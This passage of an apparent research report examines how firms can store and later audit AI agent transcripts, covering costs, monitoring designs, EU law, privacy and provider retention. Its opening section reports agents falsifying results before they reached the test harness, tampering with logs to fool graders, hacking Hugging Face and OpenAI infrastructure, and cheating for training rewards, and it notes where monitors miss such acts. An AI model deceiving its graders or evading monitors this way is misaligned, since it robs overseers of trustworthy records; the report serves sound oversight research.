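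OpenAI seems to say the opposite. It reports that models sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs to deceive the automated graders, but that none of the attempts its staff observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

Both statements can be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed the log after the harness wrote it. Wijk and colleagues also found no successful change of that kind up to 13 July. Agents edited some files that recorded their actions, but these were separate from the transcripts the investigators read. In the 96 cases, the agent interfered before the result reached the harness, so the harness recorded the false result it received, and a tamper-evident log would not have detected the interference.

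If OpenAI means that its monitors always saw what really happened, the statements conflict, unless the monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received. Wijk and colleagues say that if OpenAI had run a scorer, the scorer would probably have used the kind of transcripts they received. OpenAI's sentence comes from a discussion that also covers training, so it may refer to other attempts. Neither report addresses the other's statement, and the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

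The first reading is more likely, but it is less reassuring than OpenAI's wording suggests, because the monitors may still have read false results. However, the preparations for a false entry appeared in the transcript, and the agents didn't seem to try to disguise their chains of thought. A monitor that reads a run from the beginning therefore has a better chance of noticing when the run's results stop being trustworthy than one that reads only a few later steps. OpenAI's plan to install more sensors on the machines that host its agents could provide an independent check, if the agents can't reach those sensors too.

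Agents may also have edited the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained wide control of the systems around it the day before. The researchers saw no successful edits and little reason for agents to make any, so they consider it unlikely that much was changed, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

### From the act to its discovery

The incident consisted of several separate events, which came to light in different ways.

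| Event | When it happened | When investigators noticed | When the public learned | What revealed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First message board | From 12 May | Around 26 May | 5 August | An internal team |
| Administrator control of the package store | 26 June | 5 July | 5 August | An outage and an alert |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July at Hugging Face, 20 July at OpenAI | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face's security telemetry, then a comparison of the two companies' findings |
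| Break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure | 19 July | 19 July | 5 August | A security alert |
| Rewards for cheating in training | Before the July tests | After 20 July | 26 August | OpenAI's audit of old transcripts |
| Falsified transcripts | From 9 July | 15–16 August | 26 August | The METR and Redwood investigation |

Investigators found only the last two events through transcripts, both times while already looking into a known incident. Ordinary security alerts, an outage and the victim's own telemetry revealed most of the others. OpenAI had no monitor reading the transcripts as they came in, so these events don't show that transcripts are poor at revealing attacks. The transcripts were most useful for explaining what had happened and for finding faults that had set off no alarm.

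Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. On 30 July, Anthropic described breaches of three organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest test at least three months after it took place. Anthropic later admitted that its monitoring had largely missed evaluations, which helps explain how such breaches could escape notice.

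The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to search their own records. A developer that has kept its transcripts can search them for behaviour a competitor has reported, even if its own monitors did not flag it at the time, much as security teams search old logs for published traces of a network attack.

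## What it costs to store the logs and to read them

In 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts to find four evaluations in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One dated from January but was not discovered until August. Such a search requires paying to store the transcripts and to have a model read them. For ordinary text, having a model read it once can cost over a thousand times as much as storing it for two years.

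### An estimate for ten million runs

If an agent takes 200 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning, tool calls and results, the run contains 400,000 tokens of distinct text, or 1.6 MB at four bytes per token.

The harness usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, as *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) explains, so the input keeps growing. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the first call has 2,000 tokens of input and the 200th has 400,000. The inputs of all 200 calls total 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 40.2 million tokens, or about 160 MB. A harness that saves the full input of every call stores about a hundred times as much as one that saves each piece of text once.

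Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists hourly rates that come to about $0.02 per gibibyte (1.07 GB) per month for standard storage and $0.0012 for archive storage, though rates vary by region. For 10 million runs:

| What the firm keeps | Size | Standard storage, per year | Archive storage, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each piece of text once | 16 TB | $3,600 | $215 |
| The full input of every call | 1.6 PB | $360,000 | $21,600 |

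A monitor that reads the distinct text once would process 4 trillion tokens. At $2 per million tokens, an assumed price for a mid-range model, that costs $8 million, or 80 cents a run. Keeping the same text in standard storage for two years costs about $7,200. Storing the wasteful version of the log for two years costs $720,000, less than a tenth of the cost of one reading.

In the earlier option calculation, we assumed that storing the logs costs a fifth as much as rereading them. Here it costs about a thousandth as much, so a firm that keeps its logs and never finds a reason to audit them loses very little money.

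A single pass costs eighty cents, but a close investigation costs far more. The METR and Redwood researchers spent about $300 in credits per transcript on the Hugging Face incident, partly because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

### Checking the estimate against real volumes

In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured what eight agent frameworks (ready-made harness software) leave on disk. In one task, the agent read the same 2 KB status file 200 times. LangGraph, which saves the full history at every step, left 323 MB, while frameworks that limit how much history they save left between 1.4 and 36.4 MB. For the three frameworks that save everything, doubling the number of steps multiplied storage by 3.3 to 3.9, close to the estimated factor of four.

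Yu and colleagues also looked at a supply-chain quoting system in commercial use. Its operator reported about 56 GB of logs over roughly 1,000 rounds of work, or 56 MB a round. At that rate, ten million rounds would take up 560 TB and cost about $125,000 a year in standard storage. The median task produced 715 KB, so a few very large tasks account for most of the total.

*13 million tool calls*, from the search and security software company Elastic, reports 13 million events from its staff's use of the coding agent Cursor. The events came from more than 1,100 machines over about two months, or about 200 per machine per day. If each event represented one 2,000-token step, the full text would take up 104 GB and would cost $2 a month to store and $52,000 to read once, or about $47 per machine. The true cost would probably be lower, because a single shell command can produce several events, one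 before it runs and others afterwards.

Elastic's script records commands, file paths and tool names but leaves out prompts, file contents and model responses. Elastic gives privacy, not cost, as the reason, and says the limit made the rollout easier for its engineers to accept.

Anthropic works on a much larger scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that its monitors analysed over a billion agent decisions that month. If a decision is roughly one step, a billion decisions equal five million 200-step runs, so the estimate's ten million runs equal about two months of Anthropic's internal work.

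However, Anthropic's transcripts must be shorter than the ones in the estimate. Its after-the-fact monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the rate as one to two per 1,000. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, with only two to five decisions in each if they come from the same agents. Anthropic may cut long runs into pieces, or the monitor may cover a lot of other traffic. Reading all 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's search at 80 cents each would have cost $385 million, so those were probably short too, or a cheap filter removed most of them first.

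### Screenshots, video and search

Agents that operate a computer through its screen produce images as well as text. The next table is based on the assumptions that a screenshot takes 200 KB to store and 1,500 tokens to read, that video is recorded at one megabit per second (450 MB an hour), and that the monitor reads one frame per second.

| Log of 10 million runs | Size | Standard storage, per year | One reading |
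| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 16 TB | $3,600 | $8 million |
| Text and a screenshot at every step | 416 TB | $93,000 | $14 million |
| Text and an hour of video | 4.5 PB | $1 million | $116 million |

Reading still costs more than storage in every row. But a monitor doesn't need to watch every second of a video. If it looked at one frame per step, reading would again cost $14 million, as much as keeping the video in standard storage for 14 years. Video is therefore the only kind of record here that a firm might reasonably delete early, or cut down to the frames around each action, to save money.

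Making the text searchable adds little to the cost. Storing it in tables suits questions such as "which runs opened this web page?", and AWS's *Amazon S3* lists table storage at $0.0265 per gigabyte per month, or about $4,700 a year for the 16 TB, plus various fees. Searching by meaning takes more space. The firm cuts each run into, say, 800 passages and has a model turn each passage into a list of about 1,000 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. With AWS's example sizes, the index for 10 million runs would be about three times as large as the text and cost $34,000 a year. Producing the numbers would cost another $80,000 if the model cost two cents per million tokens (again an assumption).

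Searching the logs could be worth the cost. A search for passages about changing a test's expected value might turn up 5,000 runs, which a monitor could read for $4,000. The search would miss an agent that changed the test without writing anything about it.

### Saving on storage

The simplest way to save space is to store repeated text once. A program cuts the records into blocks, computes a hash of each, keeps one copy of each distinct block, and replaces every repeat with the hash. Yu and colleagues reduced the frameworks' records by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7 this way, and all 310 files passed the restoration tests.

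An auditor loses no information this way as long as the archive also records which blocks went into each model call. Yu and colleagues rebuilt all 194 calls they tested, but they took the boundaries between calls from a separate log. Only two of the six frameworks with complete histories keep the system prompt in their records. The other four leave it in the program's code, so a firm that has since changed the code may no longer know what instructions the agent had.

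Shared blocks also make deletion harder. If a customer asks the firm to erase his data, the firm can remove a block only when no other run needs it. Yu and colleagues recommend a separate store for each customer.

Ordinary compression shrinks repetitive records even further. It would reduce LangGraph's average of 5.1 MB per task to about 0.04 MB, compared with 0.5 MB for the shared blocks. But the firm has to unpack the whole archive to read one entry.

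Google Cloud's archive storage costs a seventeenth of its standard rate, but Google charges $0.05 per gibibyte to retrieve data and bills for at least a year even if the customer deletes the file sooner. It also charges for each file written or read. With one file per run, retrieving all 16 TB costs about $1,250. If the harness had saved every step as a separate file, the two billion write requests would have cost $100,000, many times the price of storing the text.

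Of these ways to save money, only leaving content out permanently weakens a later audit. If reasoning makes up a quarter of the text, discarding the reasoning saves only about $900 a year on 10 million runs.

### Saving on reading

A 1% random sample costs $80,000 to read instead of $8 million, but it misses about 99% of the serious cases.

A firm can also trim what the monitor reads. *TraceLite* (2026) shortens coding agents' histories while they work, partly by removing repeated text and by dropping what the agent saw in files before it edited them. This cut input tokens by 33% and cost by 21%. In the invoice run, however, the old version of the file contains the test's original value, which an auditor needs even if the agent doesn't. A firm that trims transcripts for its monitor should therefore keep the originals.

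Filtering the logs with a cheap model first saves the most money. Suppose a small model reads everything at 10 cents per million tokens and passes 5% of the text to the $2 model. Each stage costs $400,000, so the total is a tenth of the original $8 million. The drawback is that the audit misses any serious run the small model fails to flag, as happened with the gate in Zhang, Yang and Xu's tests.

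### The cost of checking actions live

A live monitor reads a run while the agent works, which can cost much more than reading it once at the end. If the monitor receives the whole history at every step, it takes in 40.2 million tokens per run. Model providers charge less for the part of a prompt that repeats the start of the previous one. If they charge a tenth of the normal price for that part, live monitoring costs $8.76 a run, 11 times as much as reading the run once afterward.

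The agent resends its history in the same way, so its input also costs $8.76 at the same prices. Checking every step with full context roughly doubles the input cost, while reading the log once afterwards adds 9%.

Developers have found cheaper ways to check actions as they happen. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a three-stage monitor. In Apollo's own traffic, fixed rules settle 55% of actions, and a cheap model checks the rest and escalates about 6% of all actions to a stronger model for a decision. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much per action as the stronger one, the whole system costs about a tenth as much as running the stronger model on every action.

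The best-documented overheads are for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for dangerous content such as help with chemical weapons. The first generation raised computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. It also refused 0.38% of real traffic, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the extra computing and the refusals limited its use.

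The newer system starts with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes. The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and a larger classifier then examines those. Wrongful refusals fell to 0.05% and computation fell 40-fold, according to the United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*. A 40-fold cut from 23.7% would leave 0.6%, a little below the usual figure of about 1%, so the two comparisons may start from different baselines.

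An operator's own monitor may add more than 1%, because these classifiers look for a few kinds of content in a conversation, which is easier than deciding whether step 140 of a long run broke an instruction given at step 3. An auditor also can't run the probe on an old transcript, because a transcript doesn't include the model's internal activity. The auditor would need the old model's weights to recreate it.

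Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring. Mint describes the same figures as covering safety work in general, so monitoring presumably used only part of that share, and the figures would overstate its overhead.

### People's time

Anthropic's live monitor blocked some 21,000 decisions in August, or about one in 47,000. Its other monitor flags 100,000 transcripts each week, and further automated review narrows these to about 50 for people to review. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 17 hours. Reviewing all 100,000 at that rate would require more than 800 full-time reviewers.

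At $100 an hour, the 3,400 hours of checking calculated earlier for a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would cost $340,000, compared with $8 million for the model. At the 2.4% false alarm rate from the *AgentForesight* experiment, checking would take people 80,000 hours and also cost $8 million. If a firm saves money with a cheap first filter, people start to cost more than models at a much lower false alarm rate, so the firm may gain more from reducing false alarms than from finding a cheaper model.

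A narrow question can leave very little for people to read. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), a secondary account of an Anthropic risk report, describes a faulty setting that stopped a classifier for biological risks from running for nearly a year on a system with 133 million contractor conversations. The setting also switched off the tags that would have marked suspicious conversations. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the retained logs, and staff checked 62 flagged conversations by hand. They found no misuse that had given an attacker usable help.

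### Is monitoring at scale affordable?

Srikumar and Nguyen argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026) that most firms can't yet monitor their agents at scale. Their example is a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and credit histories. They say that if every model call, reasoning step and tool call is logged, the data becomes too expensive to retain and process. Live checks add significant computing costs, they say, and someone still has to review the alerts. They cite a burnout rate of 71% in computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day.

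They recommend that firms monitor high-stakes agents more heavily than others and log at "the right level of detail" instead of recording every step. Network engineers similarly began to record one packet in 1,000.

The first recommendation is sound. The second is a poor way to save money, at least for text. The bank could store the complete log of ten million client checks for less per year than the price of a used car, and decide later which ones to read. If it logs only one step in 1,000, it can't recover the other 999. Reading the log once later also costs little compared with running the agents, if the bank uses a model in the same price range.

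Their other objections are harder to answer. Other companies hold part of the bank's data and don't share it, and cheap storage doesn't change that. Judging whether an agent's refusal of a client was defensible or discriminatory requires an expert, whose time costs more than the $100 an hour assumed here. The storage price also leaves out the staff who maintain the archive and protect it from intruders, and for a small firm they may well cost more than the disks.

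### Does waiting make a second reading cheaper?

That depends on whether the firm wants the same quality of reading at a lower price or the best reading available.

The cost of a given task tends to fall. Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to computation in the 2025 version and about 1% in the 2026 version, which also made fewer wrongful refusals. Most of that gain came from a better design, and it concerns one well-studied task, so other kinds of audit may not see a 20-fold fall. The fault-finding experiments also suggest that costs can fall, since better methods made cheap models more useful.

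The newest models can cost more than the ones before them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it charged twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8, its previous flagship, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*. That was still about half the price of Claude Mythos Preview.

Suppose the firm spends $8 million to read its ten million transcripts in 2026 and reads them again in 2028. The price changes below are assumptions.

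| Second audit in 2028 | Cost in 2026 | Cost in 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model as good as the 2026 one, at a quarter of the price | $8 million | $2 million |
| The best model of 2028, at twice the price | $8 million | $16 million |
| A filter at a quarter of the price, then the best model on 5% of the text | $0.8 million | $0.9 million |

The first row suits a new question that the 2026 model could have answered, such as which runs changed a test. The second suits a search for faults that the 2026 model couldn't recognise, which is the main reason to audit again. In the third row, the firm spends about the same money as before and uses the better model, but only on the runs that the cheap filter selects. If the filter misses the same faults as the 2026 monitor, the firm will pay for the better model without running it on the transcripts that contain those faults.

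The archive will also have grown by 2028. If the firm adds ten million runs a year, the archive will hold 30 million, and reading them all at a quarter of today's price will cost $6 million instead of $2 million, which is still less than the first audit. If the firm's use of agents triples each year, the archive will hold 130 million runs, and reading them all at the same reduced price will cost $26 million.

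## What law and privacy require of agent logs

Keeping every transcript can be illegal even when a firm can afford it. Under European law, some operators must keep logs for at least six months, but almost all operators must delete personal data they no longer need. Model providers also set their own retention periods, and a court can order a company to keep logs it had promised to delete.

### Whose data is in a transcript

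Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. A customer, Maria, writes that a heater burned her hand. The agent opens her order history, an employee's notes on her last phone call, an email in which the courier names the neighbour who accepted her parcel, and a spreadsheet of complaints about the same heater from 40 other customers. It then offers her a refund.

The transcript now holds data about more than 40 people, most of whom don't know that an agent has read about them. Information about Maria's burn counts as health data, which European law protects more strictly than a name or an address. If the agent opened a settings file containing the password to the order database, the log contains that password. The log also shows what staff asked the agent to do and when, so it can raise the same legal questions as other employee monitoring.

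Most firms keep payroll, customer mail and passwords in separate systems with separate permissions. An archive of agent transcripts can undo that separation, because agents with access to different systems all write to the same log. An intruder who can read the log gets a copy of whatever the agents opened.

One mistake can expose a whole log. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported the problem, but it is unclear whether anyone else had already copied the data.

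### The duty to keep logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has three provisions on logs, which apply only to high-risk systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the fields covered. Some AI built into products such as medical devices also counts as high-risk.

- Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
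- Under Article 19, the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- Under Article 26(6), the deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months. Both retention duties apply unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 26* and the copy of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

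The Act is much less specific about content. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logging of events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. The article sets out a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, including the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

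For other systems, Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, tool results or reasoning, and it doesn't clearly require a full transcript. A provider could therefore argue that event telemetry is enough. That argument would be weak for an agent that screens job applicants, because an entry recording that the agent read a file in 40 milliseconds won't help anyone find out whether the agent discriminated.

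The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also delayed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed fields, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring agent that goes on sale to private companies in mid-2027 and never changes would therefore be exempt from the logging rules. But developers replace the models in their agents every few months, so they would soon have to ask whether a new model is a significant change in design.

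The same regulation lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order operators under its supervision to retain all the data it considers necessary for checking compliance. The AI Office has five years to act against an infringement. An operator that deletes its logs after six months may have to defend itself without them at any point in the following four and a half years, which is a good reason to keep them longer.

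### Which agents the duty covers

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported doubts about whether agents always meet the Act's definition of an AI system. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives the preliminary view that the existing definitions are sufficient to cover them. An agent must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including logging, only if it qualifies as one.

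Neither fixing a rounding bug nor answering complaints about heaters falls into any of the listed fields. These tasks alone therefore don't give the invoice firm or the shop a duty under the AI Act to keep its agent's logs.

How the developer markets the agent could change this. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding hiring in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests the agent can be used for it. On this reading, many general-purpose office agents would need logs even when a customer uses them only for invoices. The guidelines are a draft for consultation and would not bind the courts.

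The draft also counts a decision-making system and the agents that pass data to it as one system (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A bank therefore can't avoid the duty by splitting a credit decision among five agents that each do something harmless.

A customer can also take on a provider's duties. If the invoice firm starts using its coding agent to rank job applicants, it may have changed the agent's intended purpose and made the system high-risk. The firm would then be responsible for making sure the system can produce logs, as well as for keeping them. As an employer, it would also have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

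### The duty to limit and delete

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies whenever an organisation within its reach handles information about identifiable people, so it covers far more agents than the AI Act's logging rules do. Four of its requirements affect an archive directly:

- **Purpose limitation:** the operator must have a specific purpose when it collects the data, and can't later use the data for an incompatible one.
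- **Data minimisation:** it may hold only what it needs for that purpose.
- **Storage limitation:** it may keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires.
- **Erasure:** in some circumstances, a person can require it to delete data about them.

Retroactive auditing conflicts with all four, because much of its value lies in answering questions nobody has thought of yet. An operator can reduce the conflict by stating its purpose in advance. "Checking whether our agents made errors or broke instructions, including with better tools later" is reasonably specific, unlike "anything we may want to know". A firm that kept transcripts to check its agents would have trouble justifying a later search of them to identify its least productive employees.

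The blog datenschutz notizen treats the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. This helps a firm with a high-risk system justify keeping logs for the first six months, but the firm needs another justification to keep them longer.

### Maria asks for erasure

Suppose Maria complained in March 2026 and asks the shop in October to erase everything about her. The shop normally has one month to respond. It wants to keep the transcript until 2031, when it hopes a much better monitor will find mistakes that today's monitors miss.

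Maria can argue that the shop has settled her complaint and no longer needs her data. If the shop relies on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require her consent, she can also object. The shop must then show compelling grounds that outweigh her interests, or that it needs the data for legal claims. The GDPR also lets the shop refuse erasure when the law requires it to keep the data, and for some research and statistics.

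The shop has good reasons to keep the transcript. If the agent wrongly refused refunds to hundreds of people, the old transcripts may be the only record of who they were, and the shop could use them to repay those customers. Maria might benefit too. Erasure requests may also come mostly from unhappy customers, so granting them all could make the agent look better in the remaining transcripts than it was. The shop also couldn't recover deleted transcripts if it discovered a fault a year later.

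Maria can reply that an audit of the agent doesn't need her name, her address or the state of her hand. The shop has no evidence that anything went wrong in her case, and each extra year of storage gives intruders more time to steal her data. The AI Act doesn't help the shop either, because the shop's complaints agent probably isn't high-risk, and the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have run out anyway.

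Existing guidance supports her more than the shop. The United Kingdom has nearly the same rules, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, tells organisations not to collect personal data on the off-chance that it might be useful. But it accepts that they may hold information for a foreseeable event that may never happen, if they can justify it. France's regulator, the CNIL, recommended in 2021 that organisations keep logs of access to personal data for six months to a year, or up to three years in special cases. Those logs contain much less than a transcript does, so keeping full transcripts for five years would be hard to defend.

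The shop's best argument for keeping the transcript is that the burn could lead to a lawsuit. Under EU product liability law, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The shop could reasonably keep the transcript in restricted storage until that period ends, and use it only if there is a claim. The period would end in about 2029, two years before the planned audit.

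After that, the shop should probably keep only a version without personal details, showing which policy the agent read, what it decided and why. Removing Maria's name may not be enough, because if the transcript still gives the time and exact amount of the refund, the shop can match it to her payment record and the GDPR still applies. A court might accept a longer period if the shop had named a particular risk and chosen a short list of runs. But if the shop could keep transcripts simply because monitors will be better in 2031, it could keep every customer's transcripts indefinitely for the same reason, and the storage limit would have no effect.

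The shop also has to erase copies of Maria's complaint, which may be in backups, the search index, a monitor's summary and the set of labelled transcripts the shop uses to compare monitors. If it removes transcripts from that set, it should rescore the old monitors on the remaining ones so that it can compare them fairly with new monitors.

### How long the model providers keep transcripts

A model's provider also keeps copies of an operator's calls for a time. The table shows OpenAI's terms and those in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, both as of November 2026, and Google's published terms from 2025, which may have changed. "Zero data retention" is an agreement that the provider won't store prompts or responses after answering a request.

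| Service | How long the provider keeps content | Zero data retention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's main text interfaces | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | For approved customers |
| OpenAI's hosted agents | 30 days in those logs; the agent's stored state until the customer deletes it | No |
| Anthropic's most capable models | 30 days | Only with special authorisation |
| Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts | Until the customer deletes the transcripts | No, unless the customer hosts them |
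| Local Claude Code transcripts in Anthropic's Compliance API | Six years by default | Local sessions under zero retention are not captured |
| Google's Gemini API | 55 days for abuse monitoring | On Google's cloud platform, under certain conditions |

Zero retention is mostly unavailable for hosted agents because they need to store their state between steps, so a firm that wants the provider to hold no archive has to run its own harness. If a firm does want an archive, the provider may already have one, and six years of retention would be long enough for the invoice firm's audit in 2028.

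Zero retention has exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, and it says it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. To investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's zero retention for a particular model, with written notice. Data that an agent sends to outside tools falls under the policies of the companies that run those tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that consumer ChatGPT plans never had zero retention.

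### What zero retention rules out

A provider that stores nothing can still check each request as it arrives and block or flag it, but it can't go back and review earlier work. If OpenAI or Anthropic builds a better monitor in 2028, it can't run that monitor on work from 2026 that it didn't keep.

Live review of an agent covers more than the latest request, because each request usually includes the whole conversation so far. But the monitor can't compare the run with last week's runs or with other accounts. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* repeats an example of two conversations that could each be ordinary research: someone asks about a company's software weaknesses in one, and about remote access or security tools in the other.

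In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for what it calls Covered Models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. According to Channel Insider, Anthropic had predicted in a risk report that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

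OpenAI used this as a selling point in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) nevertheless accepts Anthropic's main argument, that some risks become visible only across several interactions. OpenAI's solution, Private Safety Processing, lets automated systems compare related interactions while the content stays on the customer's servers or in encrypted storage. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI then receives a narrow safety signal but not the prompts or responses behind it.

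Anthropic soon announced a similar arrangement, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, with storage in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for misuse in a rolling window of traffic, and the customer's staff review what those systems flag. Until this is ready, eligible customers can use Claude Fable with zero retention for their own internal work, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

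Both companies now say that somebody has to keep the content for a while, and they disagree mostly about who holds it. Their argument is plausible, but neither announcement gives the number of attacks that stored data has revealed. Thirty days is also short compared with the 15 months that the SolarWinds attackers went undiscovered.

Zero retention binds only the provider, so the invoice firm can still keep its own transcripts and audit them later. But those transcripts may contain only a summary of the agent's reasoning, and if the provider stores nothing, there may be no readable copy of the original reasoning.

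### The New York Times and the ChatGPT logs

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper wanted to use ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it had reproduced *Times* articles, and worried that OpenAI was deleting the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to delete.

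The order applied to ordinary ChatGPT accounts and to most users of OpenAI's API. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention. Someone with an ordinary account who deleted a chat about an illness that summer could not count on OpenAI erasing it within the usual 30 days. OpenAI no longer had to preserve new logs after 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

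In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing information that identified the users. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size, but then asked to hand over only the conversations that matched certain searches. It argued that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He found that removing identifying details and limiting who could see the data gave users adequate protection, and he noted that they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

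That last point would be weaker for an agent's logs. Maria's neighbour and the 40 customers in the spreadsheet gave the agent no information themselves, but a court could still order the shop to produce a transcript that names them.

The case shows that others can request a company's logs for purposes unrelated to why the company kept them. OpenAI stored conversations to provide a service and detect abuse, and the plaintiffs wanted them as evidence for their copyright claims. A firm that builds an archive to audit its agents should expect unhappy customers, dismissed employees and competitors to request it in lawsuits. It can't safely delete the archive once a lawsuit is likely, because courts can punish the destruction of evidence. A short retention period set in advance is easier to defend, but it prevents audits after the logs are deleted.

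### What each compromise costs a later monitor

Operators can protect people's data without deleting every transcript. Every method of doing this has a drawback, and keeping only hashes of the content has the most serious one, because a monitor then has nothing to read.

**Redaction** removes names, addresses and secrets before the log is stored. Passwords are the easiest case. If a label such as "password for the order database" replaces the password, an auditor can still see that the agent read it, but a thief can't use the label to log in. Names are harder because an auditor may need to tell people apart. If the agent sends Maria's details to another customer by mistake, and redaction replaces both names with "name", the log no longer shows the error. Consistent labels such as "customer 1" and "customer 2" keep the error visible, though the GDPR still applies if anybody can link the labels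 to people.

Redaction programs also miss some personal details. If a transcript contains 50 personal details and the program has a 99% chance of removing each one, about 40% of such transcripts will still contain at least one, so the operator has to protect a redacted archive almost as carefully as the original.

**Separate keys** allow selective deletion. The shop encrypts everything about Maria with one key and destroys that key when it has to erase her data, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. A monitor that has the key can read her data until then. The shop also has to decide what to do with entries about several people, such as the spreadsheet. Encrypting them with Maria's key would mean that her request erases other people's records too, but otherwise her data in those entries would survive.

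This works only if nobody has kept a spare copy of the key or any decrypted text, for example in a search index or a monitor's report.

**Privacy-preserving summaries** keep patterns and discard individual cases. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024. An AI model first summarises each conversation without private details. The system groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then drops groups with too few users or conversations and checks the rest for private information. Analysts see only the resulting groups. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, which was clear from the pattern across accounts even though no single conversation had looked like a violation.

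Clio would be useful for learning that one model version often edits failing tests, but not for finding a hundred serious cases among ten million transcripts, because a group that small may never appear in its results. Its summaries also reflect what a 2026 model selected as important. If the summary of the invoice run reads "fixed a rounding bug, tests pass", a monitor in 2028 can't recover the edit to the test from it.

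**Access only for cause** leaves the transcript intact and restricts who may read it. By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the conversations it retains for Covered Models. A small group of approved reviewers can read them under controlled conditions, for example after an automated system flags the content, and a tamper-proof log records each access. This restriction barely limits a later monitor, provided that the rules allow it to reread everything automatically. If they allow it to reread only what the old monitor flagged, the audit will miss the cases the old monitor missed, which are the reason the firm kept the archive.

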